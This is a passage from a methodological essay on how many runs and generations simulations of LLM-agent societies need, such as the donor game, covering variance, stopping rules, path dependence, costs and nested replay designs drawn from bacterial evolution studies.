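*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/Δ)² ≈ 15.7 × (σ/Δ)².

The two numbers in brackets come from the bell curve, the first for the 5% significance level and the second for 80% power. Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of runs needed.

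*What Broke & Why* (2026) applies this to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. With a standard deviation of 5 points between runs, detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 runs per group, a 3-point gain takes 44 and a 2-point gain takes 99.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the standard deviation of scores between runs for agents that fix software bugs. They tested three models with two sets of tools and two temperature settings, running each of the twelve combinations ten times on the same 500 tasks. The best run of each combination scored between 2.2 and 6.0 points higher than the worst. At the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point improvement takes 9 runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. Many published improvements are 2 or 3 points and come from a single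 run.

Setting the temperature to zero left the standard deviation the same or raised it in every pairing of model and tools. Runs did stay identical for longer. With one model, two attempts at the same task typically first differed at the fifth token with ordinary sampling and at the 56th at temperature zero, which is still very early in a long attempt. In one example, two attempts matched for 93 tokens, then one continued with "search" and the other with "check". The first looked in a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and solved the task. A donor-game researcher therefore cannot assume that lowering the temperature makes repeated runs unnecessary.

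The figure of nine runs does not carry over to the donor game either. Each score that Bjarnason and colleagues analysed is an average over 500 tasks, and an unlucky word in one task does not affect the others. Good and bad luck largely cancel out, so the scores roughly follow a bell curve. Eleven of the twelve combinations passed a test for normality, although such a test has little power with only ten runs. A donor-game run produces a single society, in which early luck can affect everyone.

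### When outcomes fall into two classes

The formula for means can fail badly when runs end in one of two ways. Suppose successful societies have a final donation rate of about 80% and failed ones about 20%, with a standard deviation of 3 points within each class. If 80% of runs succeed, the average donation rate is 68%, which is not close to the rate in either class, and the standard deviation across all runs is about 24 points. Detecting a 10-point difference in average donation rate between two such models takes about 92 runs of each.

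A pilot of five runs is most misleading when all five succeed, which has a 33% chance of happening. The researcher will then estimate the standard deviation at 3 points, and the formula will give two runs per model.

Even without two classes, five runs give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. For first-generation donation rates in the Claude runs, the estimate is 4.2 points, with a 95% interval of about 2.5 to 12. Detecting a 3-point difference in these rates would take 31 runs if the standard deviation is 4.2 points, 11 if it is 2.5, and about 250 if it is 12.

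Averaging final resources adds to the problem because it gives too much weight to the most generous runs. Suppose three societies steadily give 80% and end with 5,413 units each, while two steadily give 20% and end with 37 each. The average is 3,263 units, and the usual 95% confidence interval for this average runs from about −390 to 6,920, even though no society can hold fewer than zero units.

Five runs that each improve a little can have the same average as five runs in which one improves enormously. It is therefore better to report the share of runs that succeeded, with an exact confidence interval, and to give donation rates separately for successful and failed runs. Each run should also have its own line on a plot, as in Vallinder and Hughes' study.

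Researchers in reinforcement learning reached similar conclusions years earlier. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) describes ten runs of one algorithm with identical settings, split into two groups of five whose learning curves differed with a *p*-value of 0.0016. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) reports a *p*-value of 0.031 from comparing five runs of an algorithm with five more runs of the same algorithm. The distribution of scores seemed to have two peaks, which may have made false positives more common than the test's significance level implies. The paper recommends at least 20 pilot runs to estimate the standard deviation, and then more runs than the sample-size formula prescribes.

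Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, found that 3 to 10 runs were typical in the field. Median scores on a set of Atari games took 50 to 100 runs to become reliable. They considered so many runs impractical for most projects, so they recommended reporting interval estimates and the full distribution of scores.

They also suggested averaging only the middle half of the results to limit the influence of extreme scores, but this suits the donor game less well. If 20% of societies collapse, all the collapses fall in the bottom quarter, which this average leaves out, so the model would look as if it never failed.

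### Thirty runs of a simulated forum

Some simulated societies vary little from run to run. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, first published in August 2025, reports 30 runs of a simulated technology forum, each lasting 30 simulated days. Tomašević and colleagues compared them with 30 separate month-long periods from a real forum on Voat, a defunct site similar to Reddit. The simulations averaged 593 discussion threads with a standard deviation of 32, while the real forum averaged 569 with a standard deviation of 146. For all nine measures in the study's power analysis, the standard deviation between runs was less than 12% of the average.

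One likely reason is that the agents had no memory of their own and inherited nothing from earlier agents. They responded to recent posts, and new users arrived with randomly assigned characteristics. A chance event early in a run had fewer ways to affect later behavior than in the donor game, where surviving agents pass on their strategies.

Even with thirty runs, at its strict significance level of 1%, the study had 80% power only for differences of at least 0.91 standard deviations. For the number of threads, it had 5% power to detect a difference as large as the one observed. The comparison may therefore have missed differences between the simulated and real forums, and Tomašević and colleagues accordingly describe the agreement as coarse.

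More simulated runs would hardly have reduced the standard error of the difference in threads. It was about 27.3, and an unlimited number of runs would have lowered it only to 26.7, because nearly all the uncertainty came from the real forum. In the donor game, by contrast, all the uncertainty comes from the runs.

### The cost of more runs

The costs per run that Vallinder and Hughes reported in 2024 make it easy to price a larger experiment.

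| Runs per model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $51 | $35 | $0.45 | $86 |
| 30 | $306 | $207 | $2.70 | $516 |
| 100 | $1,021 | $690 | $9 | $1,720 |

The 29 Claude runs needed to test a claim of 90% reliability would have cost $296. Comparing Claude with GPT-4o at 23 runs each would have cost $394. These are small sums for a research project, though they multiply when researchers also vary the prompt, the gift multiplier and the option to punish.

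Comparing two models can cost less with unequal numbers of runs. Gemini's runs were among the hardest to interpret, and a hundred of them would have cost less than one Claude run. If success rates vary equally between runs of both models, the most economical design has about eleven Gemini runs for every Claude run. With success rates of 60% and 40%, 54 Claude runs and 570 Gemini runs are as informative as 97 of each, and cost about $600 instead of $1,000.

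### Deciding when to stop

Researchers can often save money by checking results as runs finish, provided they fix the stopping rule beforehand. Without a rule, they may keep adding runs until a difference becomes significant and then stop. Five equally spaced checks, each at the 5% level, raise the chance of a false positive from 5% to about 14%.

A reliability test can be planned for 29 runs and stopped at the first failure, so it incurs the full cost only if the model keeps succeeding. A model that succeeds 60% of the time would take 2.5 runs on average to reach its first failure, so rejecting the claim would cost about $26 with Claude.

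A researcher choosing between two possible success rates can use the sequential probability ratio test. *A Simple Geometric Proof of the Optimality of the Sequential Probability Ratio* (2025) represents such rules as a coloured grid. Each cell's position gives the numbers of successes and failures so far, and its colour, chosen in advance, determines whether the researcher continues, accepts the higher rate or accepts the lower one.

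Suppose a researcher wants to tell a success rate of 60% from one of 40%, and keeps adding runs until successes are eight ahead of failures or eight behind. If one of the two rates is correct, this method gives the wrong answer less than 4% of the time and takes 37 runs on average. Fixing the number of runs in advance would require about 75 for the same accuracy. For rates of 80% and 20%, a lead of three in either direction is enough, which takes about five runs on average. Claude's three successes and two failures would leave even this test undecided, unless the three successes came first.

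If the true rate is 50%, the test with a lead of eight takes 64 runs on average and can take far longer, so a researcher with a budget also needs to set a maximum number of runs. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) also develops sequential tests, for comparing two trained policies when it is hard to choose the number of trials in advance. *Optimal Stopping for Interval Estimation in Bernoulli Trials* (2017) describes a way to build a confidence interval for a success rate in which sampling always stops by a known point.

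Lofgren, Myers and Fefferman (2026), in *When is Enough Enough?*, propose a rule for simulations in general. Researchers start with at least 30 runs, divide the variance of each outcome by its average, and keep adding runs until this ratio changes by less than a set tolerance over a set number of further runs. They choose the tolerance in advance and report it. Lofgren and colleagues object to *p*-values for simulations because anyone with enough computing time can make a trivial difference statistically significant. This objection applies somewhat to simulations with Gemini, which cost nine cents a run, but much less to those with Claude, which cost ten dollars a run.

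Their rule works poorly for counting successes. When each run either succeeds or fails, the variance divided by the average is almost exactly the failure rate. If 60% of runs succeed, then after about 60 runs one more result can't change that rate by more than a percentage point, so a researcher with a tolerance of one point would stop soon afterwards. But 36 successes in 60 runs give a 95% interval of about 47% to 72%, which doesn't even establish that cooperation emerges in more than half of runs.

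## How many generations a claim needs

A hundred runs of ten generations would give a good estimate of how often Claude societies are cooperative in the tenth generation. They would not show whether those societies stay cooperative afterward, and neither would more runs of the same length. Testing that requires longer runs, so researchers have to choose the horizon, the number of generations in a run, separately from the number of runs.

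Vallinder and Hughes simulated ten generations, but some of their wording implies claims about a much longer period. Calling a society "doomed to mutual defection" implies that it will never recover, and saying that agents "converge" to defection implies that they have stopped changing.

### Four meanings of the long run

A society is in a transient while its behavior is still moving toward a long-run pattern. If GPT-4o's donations would have kept falling after the tenth generation, that generation shows them only partway through their decline.

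An absorbing state is one that a process can enter but never leave. A Moran process without mutation has absorbing states because once all twelve players share an attitude, there is no other attitude left to copy. A donor-game society in which nobody gives is in an absorbing state only if no newcomer will ever write a generous strategy, which is hard to guarantee when strategies are randomly sampled from the model.

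A long-lived state lasts for many generations and then ends. Over ten generations, cooperation that typically lasts 200 looks the same as cooperation that lasts forever.

Finally, a process may settle into a stationary distribution, in which individual societies go on changing but the share of time they spend in each state does not. Suppose generous societies have a 2% chance of collapsing each generation and miserly ones have a 1% chance of recovering. The share of societies that are generous eventually settles at one third, where collapses and recoveries balance because 2% of one third equals 1% of two thirds.

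"Doomed" describes an absorbing state, or at least a very long-lived one. Gemini's crashes show that cooperation was not absorbing there.

### Why the start can stop mattering

In the early 1990s, game theorists examined this problem in games where a population can settle on more than one stable convention and the outcome seems to depend on its history. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, let mutations continue forever instead of studying a single disturbance. With two conventions and very rare mutations, the population ends up spending almost all its time in the convention that takes more simultaneous mutations to overturn, wherever it started.

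Young reached a similar conclusion in the same year, for players who know only part of what others have done and occasionally make mistakes. Bokrantz explains in an essay on that model that mistakes keep disturbing the process, so it can't converge to an absorbing state. Young therefore asked which states keep a positive probability as mistakes become ever rarer, and called them stochastically stable.

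For example, suppose twelve agents play the ten-round prisoner's dilemma from the discussion of tit-for-tat. In each generation, they all adopt whichever strategy currently earns more, and then each has a 1% chance of switching to the other one by mistake. In a society of defectors, a single tit-for-tat player earns less than the defectors, but two earn more. The chance that at least two of the twelve switch in the same generation is 0.6%, so a society of defectors changes to tit-for-tat after about 160 generations on average. The opposite change needs eleven simultaneous mistakes, which would take nearly 10²¹ generations, so in the very long run this society almost always plays tit-for-tat.

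But a society that starts with defectors has a 5% chance of switching to cooperation within a ten-generation experiment. A researcher who ran a few dozen societies for that long, half starting with cooperators and half with defectors, would find that the starting strategy determined nearly every outcome.

Waiting times can grow enormously with population size. With 120 agents, nine have to switch at once to make tit-for-tat the better strategy, which takes about 260,000 generations on average. Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, argued that predictions for finite horizons must account for the speed of convergence. In large populations where anyone can meet anyone, history largely determines behaviour. The wait can be much shorter when agents sit around a ring and meet only their neighbours, because a few adjacent mutants can support one another and spread.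 Ellison showed that the expected wait then stays below a fixed limit however many agents there are.

In a simulation with a threshold, larger societies of the same model start out more alike, so fewer land on the unlikely side of it by chance, but those that do can stay there much longer.

The donor game probably has shorter waiting times than these models. Half of its agents write new strategies at every generation change, and all six newcomers read the same advice, so their strategies can shift in the same direction at once. Mutation bias can also affect which convention wins. The rule that the winner is the convention that is harder to overturn assumes that mutations are about equally common under both. If stingy societies often produce generous newcomers while generous societies rarely produce stingy ones, generosity can prevail even if fewer mutations are needed to overturn it. Vallinder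 and Hughes suspected a bias of roughly this kind in Claude, and the reverse in GPT-4o.

### From ten generations to ten thousand

Path dependence can thus be real at ten generations and absent at ten thousand. Suppose a society is always either generous or miserly, and switches with the same probability *r* per generation in both directions. After *t* generations, a society that started generous is more likely to be generous than one that started miserly, by

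(1 − 2*r*)ᵗ.

The table gives this advantage in percentage points.

| Reversal rate per generation | After 10 generations | After 100 | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 28 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 82 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 98 | 82 | 14 | 0 |
| 0.01% | over 99 | 98 | 82 | 14 |

With a reversal rate of 1%, a researcher will correctly find strong path dependence over ten generations and none over a thousand. Even in the top row, where a society reverses every 17 generations on average, the advantage is still 28 points after ten generations.

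### What five runs without a reversal rule out

Vallinder and Hughes describe crashes only in Gemini's runs. If none of the five Claude societies switched between cooperation and collapse, their ten-generation runs give 50 generations without a reversal. At a reversal rate of *r* per generation, the chance of this is (1 − *r*)⁵⁰, which falls to 5% when *r* is 5.8%. A rate of up to about 6% therefore remains possible. At that rate, half of all societies would reverse within about 12 generations, so five runs without a reversal are compatible with cooperation that usually ends soon after the experiment does.

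This calculation overstates the strength of the evidence. Ten generations contain only nine changes between generations, so there were 45 chances to reverse, which raises the limit to 6.4%. The calculation also pools the two kinds of society, although cooperation might be fragile and collapse permanent, or the other way round. Taken separately, the three successful runs are consistent with a collapse rate of up to 10.5% per generation, and the two failed runs with a recovery rate of up to 15.3%.

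The successful societies also had to become cooperative before they could lose cooperation. If they count as established from the fifth generation, they had only 15 chances to collapse in total. The limit is then 18%, and at that rate half of established societies would collapse within four generations.

### Crashes and the constant rate

All these figures assume that the reversal rate stays constant. Five runs of ten generations are as informative as one run of fifty only under this assumption, because each generation of observation then counts equally.

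The Gemini crashes cast doubt on this assumption. If "several" crashes means three, the rate is 6% per generation over the 50 generations of Gemini's main runs, which is about the highest rate consistent with Claude's runs. But the crashes came after cooperation had risen, and a society with little cooperation can't lose much of it. The risk may therefore depend on how cooperative a society has become, or how long it has been cooperative.

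In theory, the risk of a crash can grow with time because unconditional givers can multiply by chance in a cooperative society until free riders can exploit them. As a rough comparison, a neutral variant that takes over a Moran population of twelve needs 132 replacements on average, which would fill 22 donor-game generations. Unconditional givers could make a society vulnerable without taking over completely, but a crash of this kind could still easily come after the tenth generation.

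Suppose cooperation never collapses in the first ten generations, then has a 20% chance of collapsing in each later one. No ten-generation run would show a collapse, however many runs there were. Only longer runs could reveal the risk, and by the twentieth generation cooperation would have collapsed in about 89% of them.

The risk could also fall with time. The tenth-generation Claude strategy that adds 19 points to observed donations would help a society recover from a period of low donations, and most first-generation strategies might not. If later strategies are better at this, the risk is highest in the first ten generations, and the 6% limit is too high for the generations after that.

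### Two thousand generations with fixed strategies

Among recent studies, the 2026 simulation by Willis and colleagues ran for the most generations, with 512 users over 2,000 generations. This was feasible because language models took no part in the simulation. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote 9,216 strategies beforehand, each with a "Collective" or a "Selfish" attitude, and translated them into code. A donor game of the same length would have cost about $2,000 per run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and over $200,000 for 100 runs, the number that Willis and colleagues carried out for each game and group size.

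Each simulated user has a model and an attitude. In every generation, users play in groups of 4 or 64, then each compares its payoff with one other user's and may copy that user's model and attitude. Selection is weak, since a user copies an equally successful peer half the time and the largest possible payoff gap raises this only to 73%. A user's model and attitude also each have a 0.25% chance of changing at random.

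Because of these mutations, the population never settles permanently on one type. Willis and colleagues call this a "stochastic equilibrium", in which the mix fluctuates around a typical level. They estimated that level by averaging the last 100 generations of each run. This suits a claim about a stationary distribution because it leaves out the early generations. If mutation were the only force, it would shrink a difference between two starting mixes to less than 1% of its original size before the last 100 generations began.

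Across the three games, Collective users averaged between 9% and 19% of the population in groups of 64, and between 18% and 56% in groups of four. Most of these averages have a standard error of 1 or 2 percentage points. With 100 runs, the standard error is a tenth of the standard deviation between runs, so the shares typically varied by about 10 to 20 points from run to run, even after 2,000 generations.

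Welfare, the group's total payoff, varied less between runs than the Collective share did. In groups of four sharing a renewable resource, the Collective share averaged 56% with a spread of about 20 points, while welfare averaged 91% of the possible range with a spread of less than 5. Runs with quite different mixes of users reached similar welfare, partly because Gemini's Selfish strategies also did well in small groups. A simulation can therefore be reproducible in one measure but not in another.

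The spread in user mix could arise because each run wanders slowly around the same level and 100 generations are too few to average out its fluctuations, or because the runs settled at different levels. Comparing each run's average over generations 1,001 to 1,100 with its average over the last 100 would help to distinguish these explanations. If the runs kept their ranking, their differences would be lasting.

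Willis and colleagues varied settings such as the strength of selection and the number of games per generation, but not the starting mix, so their results show where populations go from a diverse start. A population that began almost entirely Collective might go to the same place, or it might stay put for at least 2,000 generations. They call their analysis "structural rather than predictive" because it is about which mixes populations move toward, not how soon a real population would get there. The donor game results, by contrast, are about what happens within ten generations.

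### A hundred generations with oscillations

*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* (ICML 2026) is closer to the donor game because its strategies are written instructions that keep mutating. Fifty GPT-4o agents played the repeated prisoner's dilemma for 100 generations, with instructions in English, French or Hindi and several patterns of who could meet whom.

Cooperation persisted in every language and network, but its level was often unstable. It swung between extremes in complete networks, where every agent is connected to every other, and in star networks, where all connections run through one central agent. Networks using Hindi drifted towards defection. Cooperation was highest in scale-free networks, where a few agents have very many connections.

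The swings matter most for the donor game, whose random pairing resembles a complete network. Suppose donation rates rise and fall between 20% and 80% over a cycle of 40 generations. A ten-generation run covers a quarter of the cycle, so a run that starts at 50% would end at 80% if the rate was rising and at 20% if it was falling. On a plot, the first would look like a success and the second like a failure, but both would be back at 50% ten generations later.

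The drift in the Hindi result was still under way after 100 generations and may be a transient, in which case the final level of cooperation depends on when the researchers stopped the simulation. How much of the difference between languages can be attributed to language also depends on the number of runs for each one.

### Collapse as the end of a run

In some simulations, the rules themselves create an absorbing state. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), language-model agents harvested a shared, renewable stock of fish. They could punish one another, learn from successful peers, and vote on a common norm. A run ended in collapse as soon as the stock fell to a minimum level or any agent starved, so no society had a chance to recover.

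Gupta and colleagues ran ten trials per condition and stopped each one after 50 rounds, partly to save money and partly because most populations in preliminary runs had collapsed by then. The same agents play throughout, so the study doesn't show whether cooperation survives across generations, as new agents replace those who built it. But if collapse is permanent and the question is how soon it happens, a cap that most populations don't reach is still long enough.

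The cap lowers the measured average survival time when some societies reach it. Groups of DeepSeek-R1 agents often survived all 50 rounds when fish were plentiful, so their true survival time was longer by an unknown amount. Suppose that, without a cap, one model's societies would last 50 rounds on average and another's 100, with each model's risk of collapse constant from round to round. A 50-round cap would reduce the measured averages to about 32 and 39, making a twofold difference look modest. Reporting the share of societies still alive at each round avoids this distortion.

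With plentiful fish, the choice of model accounted for 28% of the variance in survival time. Whether agents began with altruistic norms, selfish norms or a mixture accounted for 2%, a small but statistically significant effect (*p* = 0.030). Because so many societies reached the cap, these percentages describe survival only up to round 50.

The study is also a reason not to assume constant rates. In versions with simple rule-based agents, Gupta and colleagues noticed that behaviour under weak penalties could look stable at first and diverge only once overfishing had gradually used up enough of the stock. In a donor game, a slowly growing share of unconditional givers could have a similar delayed effect.

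### Checks on a horizon

The simplest check is to double the number of generations. Researchers who save the survivors' strategies and scores after generation ten can continue the same runs to generation twenty without repeating the first ten. If a society that counted as cooperative at generation ten has collapsed by generation twenty, its cooperation was not lasting. If every society keeps its classification but the gap between generous and stingy societies is closing, the runs may still be in a transient. A gap that shrinks by a tenth per generation is still at 39% of its original size at generation ten and 14% at generation twenty.

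Researchers can also count reversals, and should report them with the number of generations in which one could have happened. Three reversals in 200 generations suggest a rate of 1.5% per generation, with a 95% interval of about 0.3% to 4.4%. If a society counts as cooperative whenever its donation rate exceeds 50%, one that hovers around 50% will seem to reverse constantly. Most of these false reversals disappear if a society must rise above 60% to become cooperative and fall below 30% to stop being cooperative. As with the definition of success, researchers should choose these limits before they see the results.

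A stronger check of how long the start matters is to begin some runs with very generous strategies and others with very stingy ones, and see whether their outcomes converge. If the two groups become indistinguishable by generation 30, results from generation ten still partly reflect the starting strategies, but results from well after generation 30 do not. If the groups still differ at generation 100, path dependence lasts at least that long. The whole distribution of outcomes has to match, because two groups of runs can both average 50% when one contains only moderate societies and the other contains extremes.

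Even a successful meeting has limits. Runs from both extremes could converge on a cooperative state that itself breaks down 200 generations later.

### More runs or longer ones

Running 300 generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have cost around $306, or about a dollar each. The table shows three ways to use those generations, assuming that 60% of societies succeed and none reverses.

| Design | 95% interval for the success rate | Highest constant reversal rate still possible | Last generation observed |
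|---|---|---|---|
| 30 runs of 10 generations | 41% to 77% | about 1% | 10 |
| 10 runs of 30 generations | 26% to 88% | about 1% | 30 |
| 5 runs of 60 generations | 15% to 95% | about 1% | 60 |

More runs give a better estimate of how often societies succeed, because each run brings a new set of founders. Longer runs are the only way to detect a risk that appears late. If the reversal rate is constant, the choice between more runs and longer ones hardly matters, but a researcher can't check that the rate is constant without some long runs. Short runs also have a practical advantage, because separate runs can happen in parallel while the generations within a run must happen in sequence.

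When reversals are common, one long run can replace many short ones for estimating how much of the time societies cooperate. If a society has a 6% chance per generation of switching in either direction, a single run of 300 generations gives about as much information as 19 independent snapshots. At 0.1%, the same run would most likely stay in one state throughout and give little more information than one snapshot.

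A mixed design is often the best use of the money. Twenty runs of ten generations, with five of them extended by another twenty, also total 300 generations. If twelve of the twenty succeed, the interval for the success rate is 36% to 81%, not much wider than with thirty runs, and the five extended runs give some evidence of what happens up to generation thirty. The researchers should pick those five at random, perhaps separately within each outcome class, because extending only the best-looking societies would repeat the problem of studying the best run of each model.

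Strong claims about persistence are expensive to support under any design. Showing that cooperative societies have at least a 90% chance of lasting another 100 generations takes 29 cooperative runs of that length without a reversal, for the same reason that "reliably" required 29 perfect runs. With Claude, those runs would have cost about $3,000, not counting runs that never became cooperative. Splitting the same 2,900 generations into 290 10-generation runs would cost as much and would support the claim only if the reversal rate stayed constant.

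### Short deployments

A researcher might reply that ten generations are enough because real deployments are short. If a generation change represents users or companies replacing their agents, and this happens every four months, ten generations cover more than three years, which is longer than most companies would keep the same model running. The behavior of a society of GPT-4o agents after 2,000 generations would then be of only theoretical interest, and a state that lasts 50 generations could be treated as permanent.

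This is a good argument for stating a horizon rather than insisting on the stationary distribution. It also means path dependence matters more in practice, because a society that will be switched off after ten generations has no time to recover from an unlucky start. But the number of generations in a deployment depends on the pace of replacement. If users copied one another's prompts every day, a three-year deployment would contain over a thousand generations.

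A short simulation also has to start from the same conditions as the deployment it is meant to predict. Vallinder and Hughes' first generation consists of twelve agents that have read only the rules. Agents that join an existing society meet partners that already have established strategies and advice from earlier survivors, so the ten generations that matter to their users may be generations 41 to 50. Predicting those takes either a fifty-generation run from a fresh start or a ten-generation run that starts with strategies taken from that society.

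## Experiments that test path dependence directly

The evidence for a threshold in the donor game is that the two Claude runs that failed also had the two lowest first-generation donation rates. If early donations were unrelated to the outcome, every pair of the five runs would be equally likely to be the two that failed. There are ten such pairs, so the failed runs would have the two lowest rates by chance one time in ten.

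Even that overstates the evidence, because Vallinder and Hughes noticed the pattern after they knew the outcomes. They could just as easily have noticed that the failed runs had the most cautious opening strategies, or the least varied ones. The two failed runs would rank lowest on at least one of five unrelated features 41% of the time by chance alone.

The ten additional Claude runs in their supplement could provide a fairer test, because the prediction now precedes the test. If four of those runs failed and had the four lowest first-generation rates, the probability of that match arising by chance would be 1 in 210.

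But a strong correlation would not show that early generosity causes later cooperation. After twelve rounds of play, the first-generation average partly reflects the rules that founders wrote. Suppose some founders write rules that match or exceed the gifts they see, and others write wary rules. The responsive rules would raise the first generation's average and, because newcomers inherit them, later cooperation too. Raising early generosity without changing the rules would then not increase later cooperation.

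The five runs also can't show whether the effect is gradual or has a threshold. One run failed at 47% and another succeeded at 50%, which is consistent with a sharp boundary between those values but equally consistent with each extra percentage point slightly improving the odds. Researchers have to intervene in the runs to tell which explanation is right.

### Setting the starting level

The most direct experiment is to set how cooperative the first generation is, run many societies at each level, and plot the share that succeed. A threshold would appear as a steep step, a gradual influence as a slope, and no influence as a flat line.

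In *Tapes Together Strong*, Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026) mostly studied machine-code programs that evolve from random bytes and can steal energy from one another. To isolate what kept stealing rare, they also built a toy model with 1,000 agents, each of which either always cooperated or always defected. They set the starting share of defectors at 10%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 90%, ran the model for 500 generations without mutation, and repeated the experiment with 1,000 seeds.

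In each generation, the program paired the agents at random. Two cooperators gained 2 units of energy each, and two defectors lost half a unit each. When a cooperator met a defector, the defector gained 3.5 units and the cooperator lost 2. One agent's strategy then replaced the other's, and each agent's chance of being copied equalled its share of the pair's energy.

Defectors took over when the program compared the agents' energy after the game, and cooperators took over when it did so before the game. The timing mattered because it changed each agent's chance of spreading its strategy. Suppose a cooperator and a defector both start with 10 units. After the game, the cooperator holds 8 units and the defector holds 13.5, so a comparison then gives the defector a 63% chance of spreading its strategy. A comparison before the game gives each a 50% chance.

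Jha and colleagues describe one outcome for each timing rule, rather than one for each starting share. If that outcome holds at every share they tried, the toy model has no threshold between 10% and 90% defectors. The rules would then determine where the population ends up, and the starting share would affect only how long it takes to get there. This would be a clear negative result for path dependence, which runs from similar starts could not provide, however many there were.

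The donor game also selects agents by what they hold after playing, the timing that favoured defectors in the toy model. But its agents can see one another's records and give less to stingy recipients, so the toy model's result does not carry over to the donor game, though its method does.

To test path dependence this way in the donor game, a researcher needs groups of twelve opening strategies that differ in generosity. Editing a single number in a strategy is cleaner than sorting the strategies the model wrote, because the generous ones may also be more forgiving or more responsive. For example, one Claude strategy opened by donating 40% and then matched the average of the observed donations. The researcher could change the opening to 60% and leave the rest unchanged. Other runs could keep the opening and change the response rule, which would show whether generosity or responsiveness matters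 more.

A first test with two starting levels would be fairly cheap. If 20% of societies succeeded from the low start and 60% from the high one, 23 runs at each level would give 80% power and cost about $470 at Claude's 2024 price. Locating a threshold would take more runs. With 20 runs per level, a success rate near one half has a standard error of 11 points, so a sudden jump in success would be hard to distinguish from a steep but gradual rise.

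Some of the founders' giving levels need to lie within the range the model produces on its own. If Claude societies collapse whenever their founders give less than 30%, a threshold exists, but it can't explain why the runs that began at 44% and 47% failed.

### Restarting from a saved generation

A second design leaves the founders' opening strategies as the model wrote them, but starts more than one run from each set. The original experiment used each set of founders in only one run, so the effects of the founders couldn't be separated from those of later luck.

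The donor game is unusually easy to restart because only the six survivors' strategies and scores carry over from one generation to the next. A researcher needs only the twelve initial strategies to restart from the beginning.

Suppose a researcher collects ten founding generations and starts ten runs from each. These hundred runs would have cost $1,021 with Claude. Runs with the same founders can differ only because of what happens afterwards, such as who meets whom and what newcomers write. Let the final donation rate of continuation *j* from founding generation *i* be

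*Y*ᵢⱼ = μ + *F*ᵢ + *C*ᵢⱼ,

where μ is the overall average, *F*ᵢ is the lasting effect of the founders, and *C*ᵢⱼ is later chance. The aim is to find out how much of the variance in *Y* comes from *F* and how much from *C*. This is called a nested design, because each continuation belongs to one founding generation.

The table shows an invented example with four founding generations and four continuations of each.

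| Founding generation | Final donation rates | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78%, 82%, 80%, 76% | 79% | 7 |
| B | 22%, 18%, 74%, 22% | 34% | 715 |
| C | 80%, 24%, 76%, 20% | 50% | 1,051 |
| D | 20%, 16%, 22%, 18% | 19% | 7 |

The within-founders part is the average of the four variances, which is 445. The variance of the four averages is 659, but not all of that comes from the founders. Even if the founders made no difference, averages of four runs would vary by luck, with a variance of 445/4, or 111. Subtracting this leaves 548 for the between-founders part. The founders' share of the total is

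548 / (548 + 445) = 55%.

If the share were close to 100%, all continuations of a founding generation would end alike, as they do for A and D. The opening strategies would then determine the outcome, and some societies could fairly be called "doomed" from the start. If the share were close to zero, runs with the same founders would differ as much as unrelated runs, and the threshold hypothesis would be wrong, at least for the founders the model usually produces.

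A share near zero would not rule out path dependence, because chance events in the third generation might still permanently determine a society's outcome. Researchers can check this by saving later generations and restarting from those too. If societies restarted from generation two succeed about as often as any others, but those restarted from generation four almost always repeat the original ending, the outcome was settled between generations two and four.

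Founders can also have a large effect on the odds of success while accounting for only a modest share of the variance. Suppose 60% of founding generations have an 80% chance of success and the rest have a 30% chance, so that 60% of all runs succeed. If each run counts as either a success or a failure, the founders account for only a quarter of the variance, although good founders raise the chance of success by 50 percentage points. Researchers should therefore report the success rate for each founding generation alongside the variance shares.

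The 55% estimate is very rough because it comes from only four founding generations. The 95% interval for the founders' share runs from about 8% to 95%, even if we generously assume that both parts follow a bell curve. With ten founding generations and ten continuations of each, an estimated share of one half would have an interval of about 28% to 79%. Splitting the same hundred runs into 25 founding generations with four continuations each would narrow it to about 30% to 70%. Extra founding generations usually help more than extra continuations, for the same reason that extra runs help more than extra agents.

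### Replaying bacterial evolution

Biologists have used these designs for decades, mostly with bacteria, which reproduce quickly and survive freezing. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) distinguishes two meanings of historical contingency: that identical starting conditions can lead to different outcomes, and that an outcome depends on the particular history before it. In the nested design, the within-founders part measures the first and the between-founders part measures the second.

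The nested design comes from *Experimental tests of the roles of adaptation, chance, and history in evolution* (Travisano, Mongold and colleagues, 1995). The researchers began with twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* that had evolved separately on glucose for 2,000 generations. They took one bacterium from each population, founded three new populations from its descendants, and let all 36 evolve on a different sugar, maltose, for 1,000 generations. Differences between the twelve groups of founders measured the effect of history, differences between the three populations with the same founders measured the effect of chance, and the shift in the overall average measured adaptation.

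The populations began with very different fitness on maltose and ended with similar fitness, whatever their history. Their cell size, which was only weakly related to fitness, depended much more on history and chance than fitness did. An experiment can therefore find path dependence in one trait and none in another. In the donor game, societies might converge on the same donation rate while keeping different rules for punishing stinginess.

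The answer also depends on when researchers measure. Santos-Lopez, Marshall and colleagues (2021), in *The roles of history, chance, and natural selection*, applied the design to antibiotic resistance. They founded three populations from each of six strains of a hospital pathogen with different histories of exposure to one drug, then grew the populations in a second drug. After three days at a low dose, history accounted for 62% of the change and variation in resistance to the second drug, selection for 31% and chance for 8%. After twelve days of rising doses, history's share had fallen to 31% and selection's had risen to 48%.

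These percentages differ slightly from those in the invented example because they include the shift in the average as well as the spread around it. With selection left out, history's share fell from 89% after three days to 60% after twelve. If Santos-Lopez and colleagues had stopped after three days, history would have seemed far more important than it was by day twelve. They also measured resistance to the original drug in populations they had moved to another new drug, imipenem, and found that history still accounted for 75% after twelve days.

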